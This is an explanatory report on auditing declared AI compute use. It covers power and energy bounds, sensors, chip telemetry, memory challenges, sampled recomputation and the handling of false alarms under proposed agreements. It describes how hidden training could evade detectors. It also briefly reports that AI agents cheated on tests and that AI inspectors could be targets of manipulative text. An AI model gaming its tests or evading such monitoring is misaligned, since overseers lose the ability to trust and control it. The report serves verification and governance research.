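| o | Uncertainty about overhead power, divided by peak speed | 41.2 watts ÷ 312 trillion operations per second = 0.13 picojoules |
| c | Lowest energy cost of a covert operation | 0.51 picojoules |
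| g | Peak speed of covert work relative to declared work | 2 |

A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule. The value of g is 2 because the declared work uses 16-bit numbers and the A100's peak speed is twice as high with 8-bit numbers.

The energy limit rises with the amount of declared work, because the auditor is unsure how much energy each declared operation took. The capacity limit falls, because a busier chip has less time for anything else. They meet when the declared work takes up 42% of capacity:

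energy limit = (0.42 × 1.09 + 0.13) / 0.51 ≈ 1.16

capacity limit = (1 − 0.42) × 2 ≈ 1.16

At that point the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's entire declared-format capacity. This bound can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use the faster format. The bound falls to 0.2 when declared work takes up 90% of capacity, and to zero when it takes up all of it. But at 50%, which is typical of real training, the bound is still 1.0, close to the worst case.

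The values come from experiments in which Kimpson and colleagues ran a matrix multiplication on A100s in 60 combinations of number format, input data and memory location. The energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules. The number format alone changed it by a factor of 13.5, the input data by a factor of 1.9, and memory location by only 4%. Once the auditor has confirmed that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the range narrows to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. The difference between these is the 1.09 in the table.

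They also measured the power that the chip drew when it was doing no declared work, which ranged from 62.9 to 96.2 watts depending on the chip's state. Allowing for meter error widened the spread to 41.2 watts. To estimate how much energy covert work would use, they added operations to a fixed ten-second period and measured the extra energy. Energy use rose almost perfectly linearly with the number of operations.

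### What tightens the bound

More information lowers the bound. Each row of the following table adds a condition to those in the rows above it. The last column applies the A100 results to the running example.

| What the auditor knows or assumes | Bound, as a share of capacity | Share of 720,000 GPU-hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 835,000 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from rerunning it at a known clock speed | 0.34 | 245,000 |
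| Covert work uses at least as much energy per operation as two measured parts of a language model | 0.071 | 51,000 |
| The chip's overhead was that of a chip already loaded with work | 0.059 | 42,500 |

The bound falls from 1.16 to 0.34 only if the auditor knows the chip's clock speed, which no auditor can measure today. A chip's voltage changes with its clock speed, and so does the energy each operation uses. If the auditor doesn't know the clock speed, rerunning the declared work leaves the bound at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that the chip could certify its own clock readings, the operator could lock the clocks, or an antenna beside the rack could pick up the clock's radio emissions.

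The bound of 0.34 also assumes that the energy use of the auditor's chips is within 0.05 picojoules per operation of the operator's. Measurements on three other A100s were within 2% to 3% of those on the first, which supports the assumption for chips of the same model. If the auditor used another maker's chips and the difference were 0.2 picojoules per operation, the bound would be about 0.54.

The fall to 0.071 comes from an assumption about the covert work, which the auditor can't observe. The operations that used the least energy in the experiments calculated nothing useful. Kimpson and colleagues therefore measured one layer of Pythia-6.9B, a fairly small language model, as it processed real text in two configurations. They found that each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules, about five times the earlier minimum, but they don't claim that all useful computation uses this much. An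 auditor may prefer the milder assumption that covert training uses 16-bit numbers, as most frontier training does. That assumption lowers the bound from 1.16 to 0.66 in the first row and from 0.34 to 0.23 in the second.

Overhead makes up about 70% of the final bound of 0.059. If a trusted on-site sensor measured the overhead directly, the bound would fall to about 0.030.

All these figures are upper bounds on the hidden work the meter can't rule out, not estimates of how much an operator is hiding or could hide. The bound sets three unknown quantities to their worst values at once, and nobody has shown that a real workload could combine them. Kimpson and colleagues showed that hidden work equal to at least 0.41 of capacity can pass the meter's test, so the true worst case for an auditor who knows only the number format lies between 0.41 and 1.16. With measured rather than published peak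 speeds, the upper figure is 0.91.

The results may be worse for a whole data centre. The experiments used the chip's own energy counter, whereas a meter on the power cable would also measure cooling and conversion losses. Nobody has yet extended the formula from one accelerator to many that share power and cooling.

The GPU-hours in the last column assume peak 16-bit speed, so each represents more computation than an ordinary GPU-hour. At the 40% utilisation used earlier, 42,500 of them contain as many operations as about 106,000 ordinary GPU-hours.

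### Recognising training from its pattern

Total energy use is a poor measure of the amount of computation, but changes in power use over time can reveal the type of computation. In large training runs, accelerators alternate between computing and exchanging results, typically about once a second, so the facility's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. Inference has no regular cycle, because requests join and leave the batch at every step.

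The rhythm is hard to follow because it drifts: every training step waits for the slowest accelerator, so one overheated chip can slow the whole run. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) adapts a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that traces the most likely path of a wandering frequency. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of power readings taken at least twice a second, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

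If the auditor judged every five-minute period separately, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 86 false alarms in a 30-day month. Combining a day's data works better. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the method caught at least 87% of runs within a day, even against the most effective of eight hiding strategies. In small-scale tests, that strategy raised the computation needed to train a model to the same quality by 93% to 267%.

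Whether a facility meter would detect the covert job in the running example depends on how many accelerators the job used. If it took over the whole cluster for 43 minutes, its rhythm would dominate eight complete five-minute periods. If it ran on one accelerator all month, it would account for about 0.1% of the power. In the simulated data centre, small training runs that each used about 1.25% of peak power counted as normal background, so a facility meter used this way can't rule out the one-accelerator version. Other machinery with a similar cycle can also set off the detector.

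### A current sensor on each accelerator

A sensor on a single accelerator gives a much clearer signal. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) used a coil clamped around a power cable of an H200 as its sensor. The coil recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip trained models, served requests, did other work or sat idle.

The study tested a form of the signature method. It fitted a statistical model to recordings of three declared activities: reading prompts, generating tokens and standing idle. The recordings included no examples of training. The model then flagged any five-second window that differed too much from the recordings, and an alarm started when it had flagged three of five consecutive windows.

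The model flagged at least 99.9% of windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. It also detected all 188 training episodes hidden within declared inference during a day of monitoring. The shortest episode lasted about five seconds, and the median delay before an alarm was three seconds. The model raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

If the test's rate of one false alarm in 8.8 hours held for all 720,000 GPU-hours in the running example, the auditor would have about 82,000 false alarms to investigate. But one false alarm is too few to estimate the rate well, and less than half an hour of the declared work was inference, so much longer tests are needed.

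The method depends heavily on the quality of the reference recordings. If they omit a declared activity, the monitor usually raises constant alarms during that activity, which the auditor would notice quickly. For example, when the reference covered only token generation, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time. A corrupted reference is more dangerous because it can make the monitor miss training without raising extra alarms on declared work.

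An auditor should therefore witness the recordings, spread them over several days, and test the finished monitor on training it should catch. A reference from a single short session flagged 29% of honest token generation on other days. The training used in the test should resemble declared work as closely as possible, because a damaged monitor may still catch obvious cases.

The experiment used one accelerator and a model with only 168 million weights. A commercial service runs many models under changing loads, and the reference must cover each kind of declared work. An alarm shows only that the work differed from what was declared. Undeclared scientific computing set off the monitor as reliably as training did.

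### Readings from the chip's own counters

Accelerators already measure their own operation. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine built-in readings from NVIDIA chips, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, collected once a second. These readings don't expose a model's weights or data, and collecting them doesn't noticeably slow the workload.

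A classifier trained on 1,404 runs of AI training, inference and other work across nine GPU models distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. Accuracy stayed above 90% when it was trained on one data-centre GPU model and tested on another. On the hardest disguised workloads, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%, so an informed operator could defeat the classifier much more often than the 98.2% figure would imply.

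The classifier's false-alarm rate was 3.06%. If the auditor classified each of the example's 720,000 GPU-hours once, and none contained training, about 22,000 would trigger false alarms, so the classifier may be more useful for choosing where to add checks than for accounting for every hour.

Unlike a separate sensor, counters also require the auditor to trust readings from a chip that the operator controls. Rahman and Tajdari assume that future hardware will protect those readings from being altered. The problem is smaller for a cloud company that monitors its customers, because customers control only the software they run on the company's machines.

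### Testing whether memory is free

An accelerator needs a model's weights in its memory to run the model at normal speed. The auditor can therefore fill memory that the operator says is spare, and later test whether the filling is still there. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, describe such a test:

1. The auditor places a large block of random data in the accelerator's memory. Random data can't be compressed to make room for anything else.
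2. At an unpredictable time, the auditor sends a fresh random number.
3. The accelerator combines this number with the stored data and returns a hash.
4. The auditor checks both the hash and the time the answer took.

If the data is no longer in the accelerator's memory, the accelerator has to fetch it from the server's main memory over a slower connection. In a test with 60 gigabytes of data on an H100, the fetch added more than 350 milliseconds, and response times with and without it were easy to tell apart. Monfared and colleagues didn't set a formal threshold or measure error rates, and an auditor planning thousands of challenges would need both.

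The 60 gigabytes also took up three quarters of the H100's memory. The remaining 20 gigabytes could hold at most 10 billion 16-bit weights, with no space left for working data. Memory challenges are therefore most useful for accelerators that the operator reports as idle. In the running example, 1% idle time comes to 7,200 GPU-hours, and nearly filling the memory during those hours would leave little room for an undeclared model.

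On busy accelerators, the auditor has to leave enough memory for the declared work. A passed challenge then limits the size of any other model but doesn't show how much computation the chip did. It also can't detect a declared model doing undeclared work, because such work needs no extra weights.

Monfared and colleagues also tried giving accelerators puzzles to solve continuously. Other work on the same chip delays the answers, so slow answers can reveal that work. But the puzzles used extra power and noticeably slowed legitimate work, whereas occasional memory challenges barely affected speed.

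A memory wipe is a more drastic version of the same idea. The auditor has the operator overwrite all the memory in a system at once, then asks for the contents of random locations, allowing too little time for the operator to recalculate them. The wipe erases any undeclared data in that memory, including the weights of a half-trained covert model. If network taps also cover every connection, the operator can't have sent a covert job's results elsewhere before the wipe without creating traffic that it has to explain.

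*Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, estimates that wiping one compute tray of NVIDIA's GB200 system would take 43 minutes without disks and about 24 hours with them, because disks write slowly. These times are extrapolated from tests on smaller hardware. Less than one gibibyte should remain unwiped, mostly to hold the software that performs the wipe.

If the example's cluster also took 43 minutes to wipe, each wipe would use about 720 GPU-hours, as much as the covert job itself. A weekly wipe would take 0.4% of the cluster's time and a daily one 3%. Skipping the disks would make the wipe short enough to be practical but leave a place to store a model, so the data centre might have to keep its disks outside the wiped area, behind a tap. Network switches also have memory, which samdorey has not yet worked out how to wipe.

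### Adding the two bounds

The auditor can add the limit on false work inside the log to the limit on work missing from it. In the running example, 3,000 clean checks put the false share below 0.1%, or 720 GPU-hours, at 95% confidence. A residual of 5.9% allows for another 42,500 GPU-hours of missing work. Together, the audit can't exclude about 43,200 GPU-hours, or 6% of the month's computation.

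Adding the sampling limit and the residual also covers declared work that never ran. Such work makes the residual look too small, but its log entries are false, so the sampling limit already includes it. The sum has no single confidence level, because the 95% applies only to the sampling and the 5.9% holds only if all of its conditions are true.

| Clean checks | Residual from accounting | False work not excluded (GPU-hours) | Missing work not excluded (GPU-hours) | Total (GPU-hours) |
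| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 5.9% | 7,200 | 42,500 | 49,700 |
| 3,000 | 5.9% | 720 | 42,500 | 43,200 |
| 30,000 | 5.9% | 72 | 42,500 | 42,600 |
| 3,000 | 3.0% | 720 | 21,600 | 22,300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 720 | 720 | 1,440 |

Increasing the number of checks from 3,000 to 30,000 lowers the total by about 650 GPU-hours. If each logged unit is one GPU-hour, the additional checks would use 27,000 GPU-hours of recomputation, over forty times as much as they rule out. A trusted sensor that reduced the residual from 5.9% to 3.0% would lower the total by nearly 21,000 GPU-hours.

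The agreed target has to reflect the weaker of the audit's two limits. This audit could have a 95% chance of catching 720 GPU-hours of misdescribed work, but it could rule out missing work only above 42,500 GPU-hours. On chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, 42,500 GPU-hours is about 1.5 × 10²³ operations, roughly half of what it took to train GPT-3. If the parties want to rule out 720 GPU-hours overall and split that target evenly between misdescribed and missing work, the residual has to be no more than 360 GPU-hours, or 0.05% of capacity.

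No published method comes close to 0.05%. Until one does, auditors will gain most from measuring clock speeds and overhead power, and from reducing the number of hours that need an explanation. Operators could help by switching off accelerators they don't need and letting the auditor seal them so they can't run anything.

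## Telling faults from violations

A recomputed result may differ from the log because the operator lied, a chip made an error, someone recorded the wrong software version, or the facility's own equipment is faulty. Cankaya calls the difficulty of telling these causes apart the attribution problem. Operators are harder to deter if they can plausibly blame a fault, but if the auditor treats every malfunction as cheating, false accusations will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

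### Mismatches in an honest log

With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, an auditor who makes 3,000 checks a month on an honest log will find three mismatches a month on average. The chance of finding none in a given month is e⁻³, or about 5%, so an auditor who declared a violation after any mismatch would accuse an honest operator in about 19 months out of 20.

An honest operator will pass a zero-mismatch rule 95% of the time only if the average number of mismatches is no more than 0.051, because e^(−0.051) is 0.95. Over 3,000 checks, this requires a false-alarm rate below about 1.7 in 100,000.

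To show that a check is this reliable, the parties would need, by the rule of three, about 175,000 checks of known honest work without a single mismatch. That test would use almost a quarter of the cluster's GPU-hours for a month if each check covered a GPU-hour, but only about 49 GPU-hours if each covered a one-second request. A short test without false alarms gives only a loose bound on their rate. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* reports none in 0.475 hours of token generation, which shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 6.3 an hour.

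### Allowing a few mismatches

The auditor could accept a log with a few mismatches. A log with covert work might then pass too, so the auditor needs a larger sample to keep the same chance of detection. The constant in the rule of three rises from 3.0 to 4.7 if the auditor allows one mismatch, and rises further if the auditor allows more. The table applies this to a hidden share of 0.1% and a 95% chance of detection, assuming that checking a false unit always exposes it.

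| Mismatches allowed | Constant | Checks needed | Highest false-alarm rate at which an honest operator passes 95% of audits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.0 | 2,996 | 1.7 in 100,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 4,744 | 7.5 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 6,296 | 13 in 100,000 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 7,754 | 18 in 100,000 |

Suppose tests show a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 checks, and the parties want an honest operator to fail at most 5% of audits. If the auditor allows no mismatches, 2,996 checks produce 0.30 false alarms on average, and an honest operator fails 26% of audits. If the auditor allows one mismatch, 4,744 checks produce 0.47 false alarms on average, and the operator fails 8%. If the auditor allows two, 6,296 checks produce 0.63 false alarms on average, and the operator fails 2.6%. The parties would choose to allow two mismatches, which takes about 3,300 more checks than allowing none.

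At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, equal to the hidden share, the auditor would need many more checks, about 15,700, and would have to allow up to 22 mismatches. An honest log would produce about 16 mismatches on average, and a log with the covert job about 31.

Following up each mismatch usually takes less computation than drawing a larger sample. Rerunning three mismatched GPU-hours takes three GPU-hours, while a larger sample takes thousands. The allowance should also apply only to mismatches that remain unexplained after follow-up. If the auditor confirms that an entry is false, the operator shouldn't be able to excuse it as one of the two mismatches the rules allow.

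### Repeating the check

The first step is to repeat the check on independent equipment. Cankaya's design has at least three small clusters in the secure facility, one trusted by the operator, one by the auditor and one by a third party. The clusters have different hardware, software and supply chains, and the facility releases a result only if they agree. If they disagree about the same evidence, the auditor should suspect the checking equipment first.

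Repetition reduces false alarms only to the extent that errors are independent:

rate after repetition = false-alarm rate × chance that the repeat also fails

If the false-alarm rate is 0.1% and errors are independent, one honest unit in a million fails twice, and a sample of 3,000 has a 0.3% chance of containing one. But if half of the false alarms come from wrong entries in the log, such as a wrong batch size, those checks will fail every time. A sample of 3,000 from an honest log then has 1.5 lasting mismatches on average and a 22% chance of none. The zero-mismatch rule requires that no more than about 1.7% of false alarms recur.

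Random memory errors are rare and unlikely to recur. Baker and colleagues cite two studies, from 2011 and 2015. One puts the rate at up to about one error per billion hours of a device's operation, and the other at up to about thirty. At the higher rate, we would expect 0.02 errors in the example's month. The studies didn't measure arithmetic errors in today's accelerators, so the total rate may be higher. Still, an honest operator's lasting mismatches will probably come mostly from incorrect records and software problems.

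Requiring a second failure can also make an audit less sensitive. If a statistical check catches a false unit half the time, two independent attempts will both catch it only a quarter of the time. The auditor would then need about 12,000 checks instead of 6,000. For such checks, examining more tokens from the same unit and judging all the evidence together works better.

### Looking for a pattern

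If the mismatch remains, the auditor should check neighbouring units, both the hours before and after it on the same accelerator and the same hour on other accelerators. If the covert job ran on one accelerator all month, the adjacent hours are false too. If it took over the whole cluster for 43 minutes, the other false units are on other accelerators at the same time. Checking twenty neighbours takes 20 GPU-hours. If the log is honest and errors are independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per unit gives only a 2% chance of another mismatch among them. Twenty matches make a large continuous job less likely but don't explain the original mismatch.

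The auditor can also check whether mismatches come from the same machine. If three mismatches fall at random among 1,000 accelerators, the chance that at least two share an accelerator is 0.3%. If two do, that accelerator may be failing or may have run covert work. The auditor can test it with a calculation whose answer is known, although a chip that fails only occasionally may pass.

Mismatches can also cluster in time. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, the monitor wrongly flagged five of 850 five-second windows of token generation, and each was the first window of its recording. This suggests starting a workload briefly changes the current. An auditor could then treat start-up alarms separately, provided the operator couldn't relabel other alarms as start-ups.

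Suppose all three mismatches in the example come after the 14th of the month, and the operator says it forgot to record a software update. The facility can rerun those units with the newer version. The auditor should then draw new units from the same period and test whether the correction works for them too. Fifty matches among new units are much stronger evidence than an explanation that fits the three known mismatches. The original hashes must stay in the log throughout, because the correction has to account for them.

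### Escalating disclosure

If the pattern doesn't settle the matter, the auditor needs more information from the operator. In nuclear safeguards, an anomaly triggers an investigation but isn't a finding of a violation, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* recommends treating its alarms the same way. Baker and colleagues list responses to ambiguous findings in roughly increasing order of severity:

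1. The auditor asks for clarification. A permanent commission of experts from both sides can handle such questions, as in arms control.
2. The auditor investigates the suspicious site, activity or group of employees more intensively, for instance by sampling more.
3. The facility discloses more than "match" or "mismatch", or the parties let more people read the evidence.
4. In an emergency, the operator switches off some or all of its clusters during the investigation.
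5. The enforcing parties apply part of a penalty, or apply it with some probability, so that an operator can't build up a large violation from many ambiguous ones.

The second response resembles how the IAEA often handles ambiguous findings, by re-establishing a nuclear facility's physical inventory. Baker and colleagues note that this is slow and expensive. In the running example, rerunning everything on one suspicious accelerator would take 720 GPU-hours, about a quarter of the original sample. Rerunning the whole log would take 720,000 GPU-hours. Operators also have to help with such investigations, which gives them a reason to keep accurate records.

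The third response puts the operator's secrets at risk because even a few kilobytes could reveal an algorithm or some customer data. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with the operator's relevant employees, who may already have access, and letting the auditor read code directly only as a later resort. Code review may sometimes be necessary, and Scher and Thiergart propose it when a chip's activity matches no approved pattern, so that inspectors can find out whether the operator broke the rules or the classifier needs updating.

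The parties should agree on these steps before the first audit. Otherwise, every mismatch could lead to a dispute about what the auditor may see. Cankaya wants the procedure to end reliably in a finding of either technical error or malice. This may not be achievable, since some faults never recur and leave little evidence, so an agreement also needs a rule for unresolved cases.

### The objection that false alarms teach auditors to ignore real ones

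Readers of Cankaya's draft argued that it relies too heavily on deterrence. One detection is enough to deter a covert adversary only if it shows that the adversary cheated. If most alarms are false, auditors may get used to dismissing them, and an operator could expect them to dismiss a real one. The critics added that better procedures can't fully solve this, because the detector's false-alarm rate limits what any investigation can conclude.

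Cankaya's replies in the discussion mostly concerned numerical repeatability. He said that repeating inference under fixed conditions normally gives identical results, and the critic accepted this for inference but not for training. Cankaya suggested starting with inference and, for training, relying on audits of finished models until better methods exist. The critic had already argued that ambiguity would be worst in such audits. The draft calls for testing to identify typical false alarms and for an agreed procedure for handling them, but it leaves the details of investigations open.

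The strength of the objection depends on the check. A mismatch multiplies the odds that an operator is hiding a share s, as opposed to nothing, by about

1 + sq/f

where q is the check sensitivity and f is the false-alarm rate. The table assumes a hidden share of 0.1%.

| Check | False-alarm rate | Factor by which one mismatch multiplies the odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact check that fails twice, with independent errors | 1 in a million | About 1,000 |
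| Single check | 0.1% | 2 |
| Telemetry classifier of Rahman and Tajdari | 3.06% | 1.03 |

If the classifier judged 3,000 randomly drawn GPU-hours and the covert job was training, it would raise about 92 false alarms and three real ones, so any single alarm would be weak evidence. With a higher threshold, the classifier would raise fewer false alarms but miss more training. A lasting mismatch from an exact check, however, would be strong evidence that something is wrong with the log or the equipment.

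Follow-up checks add evidence from other equipment and neighbouring units, so how reliably an auditor can tell faults from violations doesn't depend only on the first check's false-alarm rate. Critics are right, though, that no procedure can extract certainty from a poor detector. Their claim that training can't be checked by sampling with little compute is overstated, because an auditor can rerun sampled steps from checkpoints.

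Auditors can also keep a running total of alarms to avoid dismissing them one at a time. If a check just meets the 1.7-in-100,000 limit, 3,000 checks a month produce about 0.6 false alarms a year. An honest operator then has about a 2.5% chance of three or more in a year, and less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of five or more. Even if each alarm had a plausible excuse, a total that high would justify a deeper investigation.

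Cankaya proposes a similar budget for faults in the secure facility, partly to protect the operator. A checking device could be designed to produce a wrong result, and the resulting disagreement would reveal one bit of information to the auditor. Too many faults should therefore make the operator suspicious of the auditor.

### Judging what the computation was for

According to Cankaya, checking whether a model is on an approved list is unambiguous and deterministic. Deciding whether a customer used an approved model for a forbidden purpose takes judgement, and Cankaya considers covert misuse of this kind the hardest violation to detect. Cankaya suggests that AI inspectors could read the evidence inside the secure facility.

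Hausenloy and Li built an early version of such an inspector from Claude, Anthropic's language model. It reads a record of hardware activity and gives a verdict, a level of confidence and the signals behind the verdict. In their demonstration, it distinguished training from inference and estimated model size. Another early design, Agentic Witnessing, lets a language model read private files and return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". An "unsure" result can send a case to people without implying that the operator did anything wrong.

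There seems to be no published measurement of how often AI inspectors wrongly flag honest logged work as having a forbidden purpose. The classifier's 3.06% figure applies to the simpler question of whether a chip was training a model. Cankaya lists a low false-alarm rate as an open requirement, along with resistance to text written to manipulate the inspector.

The closest practical experience comes from the US standards agency NIST, which used AI models to look for cheating in records of AI agents' tests. The models sometimes flagged legitimate solutions, particularly in hacking exercises, and were more reliable when they had more information about the task. NIST combined scores from several models to reduce the effect of occasional errors. People confirmed each case of successful cheating before NIST reported it, but the agency warned that it could have missed others.

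As with repeated recomputation, combining reviewers helps most when they make different mistakes. If each of three reviewers wrongly flags 3% of honest units and their errors are independent, at least two will wrongly flag the same unit in only 0.26% of cases. Requiring two flags would therefore reduce false alarms in a sample of 3,000 from 90 to about eight. If all three reviewers misread the same kind of request, the number of false alarms would stay near 90. Three copies of one model would probably share many errors.

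Until someone measures these rates on realistic logs, AI inspectors should only select cases for people to examine, and an alarm should not count as a violation. People would still have to read confidential material to confirm a case, so the parties need to agree on who will read it. The parties could also avoid some of the difficulty by writing rules that exact checks can enforce, such as a list of approved models, though a list can't rule out misuse of an approved model.

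### Missing records and refused challenges

In Cankaya's design, an operator with missing evidence fails the challenge outright, while a recomputation that gives a different result only starts an investigation. This is reasonable, because an operator can check its own files against the hashes before any audit but can't prevent every computing error.

If an operator loses the evidence for one unit in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one lost unit. With two copies that fail independently at that rate, the chance falls to 0.3%. A fire could destroy two copies in the same building, so the second should be kept at another site that meets the same security rules. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing customers' inference data adds about 0.01% or less to the cost of processing it, so cost is a weak reason for not having a backup.

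An auditor must not replace a missing unit with another draw. If an operator can't produce the evidence for 1% of its log, the missing units account for 7,200 GPU-hours, ten times the covert job, and the remaining 99% could pass every check. The auditor should therefore count missing units as false when calculating how much false work the sample can exclude.

An agreement could be more lenient about losses that the operator reports before the auditor draws the sample, because the operator doesn't yet know which units will be picked and can't use a claimed loss to avoid a particular challenge. But the auditor still can't check the lost units and must count them as possible covert computation. A limit on total losses would keep this unchecked computation from growing.

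Refusals to cooperate with an audit need their own rule. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, a refusal is presumed to be a sign of a substantive violation, much as Shavit describes for financial audits. They add that an agreement can make refusal a procedural violation. The auditor then doesn't have to prove what the withheld record contained, which may be impossible.

Some refusals have legitimate reasons. A log may contain medical records or classified information, and some AI companies let customers choose to have no data stored. Baker and colleagues suggest that large customers could keep their own records and produce them when challenged, or that operators could store data for only a few days if no discrepancies appear. They also consider exempting customers with small amounts of data, because a large violation would then require many customers to collude. The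 parties have to agree on such exemptions in advance and limit their total size. If 2% of the example's log were exempt, the auditor could not check 14,400 GPU-hours, enough for twenty covert jobs.

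## How proposed agreements and laws would use these audits

Exemptions, penalties and the auditor's right to demand evidence have to come from an agreement or a law. Researchers have designed several such agreements in some detail. Governments so far have weaker powers, mostly to ask companies for documents.

### Five proposals

Shavit proposed in 2023 that governments enforce rules on large training runs by inspecting chips for weight snapshots. The rules could limit a run's total computation, its training data or the finished model's test scores.

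In 2024, Scher and Thiergart surveyed ways for states to locate AI chips, show that known chips are not doing a large training run, and evaluate each other's models. They assume that a state might spend billions of dollars on cheating, and want verification to make a forbidden training run take over 100 times as long. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that also published Cankaya's system overview, retells their report for general readers in its *Summary* (2026).

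In 2025, Baker and colleagues described six separate sources of evidence. The same year, Harack, Trager and colleagues compared families of agreements in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They think states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources. They think rules about what data centres compute cannot be verified today but could be with five years of serious effort. They expect only limited success in verifying agreements on AI-enabled weapons.

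The example rules in Cankaya's engineering design, published in June 2026, would require states to report models during and after training, deploy only approved models and ban certain uses.

| Proposal | What gets recorded | Who checks it | Hardware needed | Cost and time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shavit | Weight snapshots and training transcripts | Inspectors from a government or international body | Chips with secure firmware, and a small trusted cluster | No total, but operators would accept 1% extra far more easily than 20% |
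| Scher and Thiergart | Where chips are and what they ran | Inspectors from other countries | A data centre that all parties trust | Chip register in under a year, reruns in one to five years |
| Baker and colleagues | Chip activity, network traffic or power use | Other parties to the agreement | Secure chips, or taps and sensors with trusted clusters | Staff-based methods need little preparation, the rest substantial research |
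| Harack and colleagues | Computation in data centres | Other parties to the agreement | Narrow-purpose devices at each site, and one mutually verified data centre | A few years of serious effort |
| Cankaya | Hashes of network traffic, and the operator's own records | The other state draws random samples | Taps and a secure facility, built from existing parts | Goals of under 10% of the hardware's price and weeks or months to install |

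In the last column, Scher and Thiergart give rough estimates of how long development would take, while Cankaya gives targets that a design should meet. The figures therefore don't show that Cankaya's system could be ready years before theirs.

The main technical change since 2023 is in how much the designs depend on trusting the chips. Shavit's design needs chipmakers to add or activate security features, so it covers older chips poorly. In Cankaya's design, each side checks results on its own machines. This works with accelerators that operators already have but requires much more security at each site.

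### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues call their sources of evidence layers. Each layer, fully developed, should be able to verify compliance without the others.

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in chips | Chips' own records of their activity | States may distrust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chip |
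| Analog sensors | Power use and similar readings, combined with reruns | Needs trusted clusters and further research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistent answers | Depends on how well people can lie |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals, hacking | Other states can't easily confirm the findings |

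Sampled recomputation matters most in the second and third layers. The three staff-based layers are useful partly because they cover what sampling misses, including unlogged work and undeclared data centres. If compute accounting has a 10% chance of revealing an omitted job and a whistleblower programme has an independent 30% chance, there is a 37% chance that at least one of them will reveal it.

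The 30% is an illustration. The true figure would depend on the size of the project, because a forbidden run on thousands of chips needs many people, while three or four might manage the 720 GPU-hour job in the running example. Whistleblower protection is still an obvious place to start. MIRI's *Summary* of its 2026 conference papers describes it as easy to introduce and says it needs no technical research.

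### Cloud companies as record keepers

Domestic regulators could begin with existing records. AI developers often rent accelerators from cloud companies, which record usage for billing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that these companies protect models from theft, keep records of large customers' computation, verify what customers tell regulators, and cut off customers who break the rules.

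A bill puts an upper limit on how much a customer could have computed. If the example's 1,000 accelerators were rented H100s, the month's bill would show 720,000 GPU-hours, or 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at full speed. An auditor could therefore rule out a 10²⁵ FLOP training run on them that month without rerunning any computation. But the bill doesn't show what the customer did with any particular 720 of those GPU-hours. Customers may also rent from several companies, so Heim and colleagues want providers to estimate the rate of computation as well as the total.

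Cloud companies can often infer the type of work from how steadily the accelerators run and how they communicate with each other. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy on data from a research cluster at MIT. They warn that a 5% error rate may be far too high if each error could lead to a false report to a regulator.

Checking which training data a customer used would require access to their code and data. Confidential computing, which uses the enclaves described earlier, could let the customer prove one fact while keeping the rest private. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, this is already possible at limited scale on NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips for work that isn't very sensitive.

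The US government began to build part of this scheme with an executive order in October 2023, since revoked. The order required cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report any that trained a highly capable model. The later California and New York laws apply to developers instead.

A cloud company's records are also less independent when the company belongs to the same corporate group as the developer, because the regulator then gets both sets of figures from one source.

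### What European officials can inspect

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the computation they used for training, and Article 91 lets the European Commission demand this documentation. Since August 2026 the Commission has also had enforcement powers. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can fine a provider that refuses access or supplies misleading information.

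In a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, Erben and colleagues examined how officials could check the total training compute a provider declares. The provider can estimate this total from its hardware (chips, hours and utilisation) or from the model (number of weights and amount of training data). Officials can compare the two estimates and make a third from electricity use.

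This comparison catches only large errors. The two estimates can differ by a factor of 2 for innocent reasons, and Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap larger than a factor of 10 as evidence of non-compliance. If a provider declared 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a run that took 1.2 × 10²⁵, the run would be above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, but the factor-of-2 gap would look normal. The provider also supplies most of the inputs, so it could submit false figures that are consistent with each other.

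Officials could also investigate models that perform far better than their declared computation would predict. Cloud companies could supply independent figures, but about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so officials would need help from other governments. Regulators could also map large clusters. The revoked US order required reports on clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which is about 100,000 H100s, or a hundred times the example's cluster.

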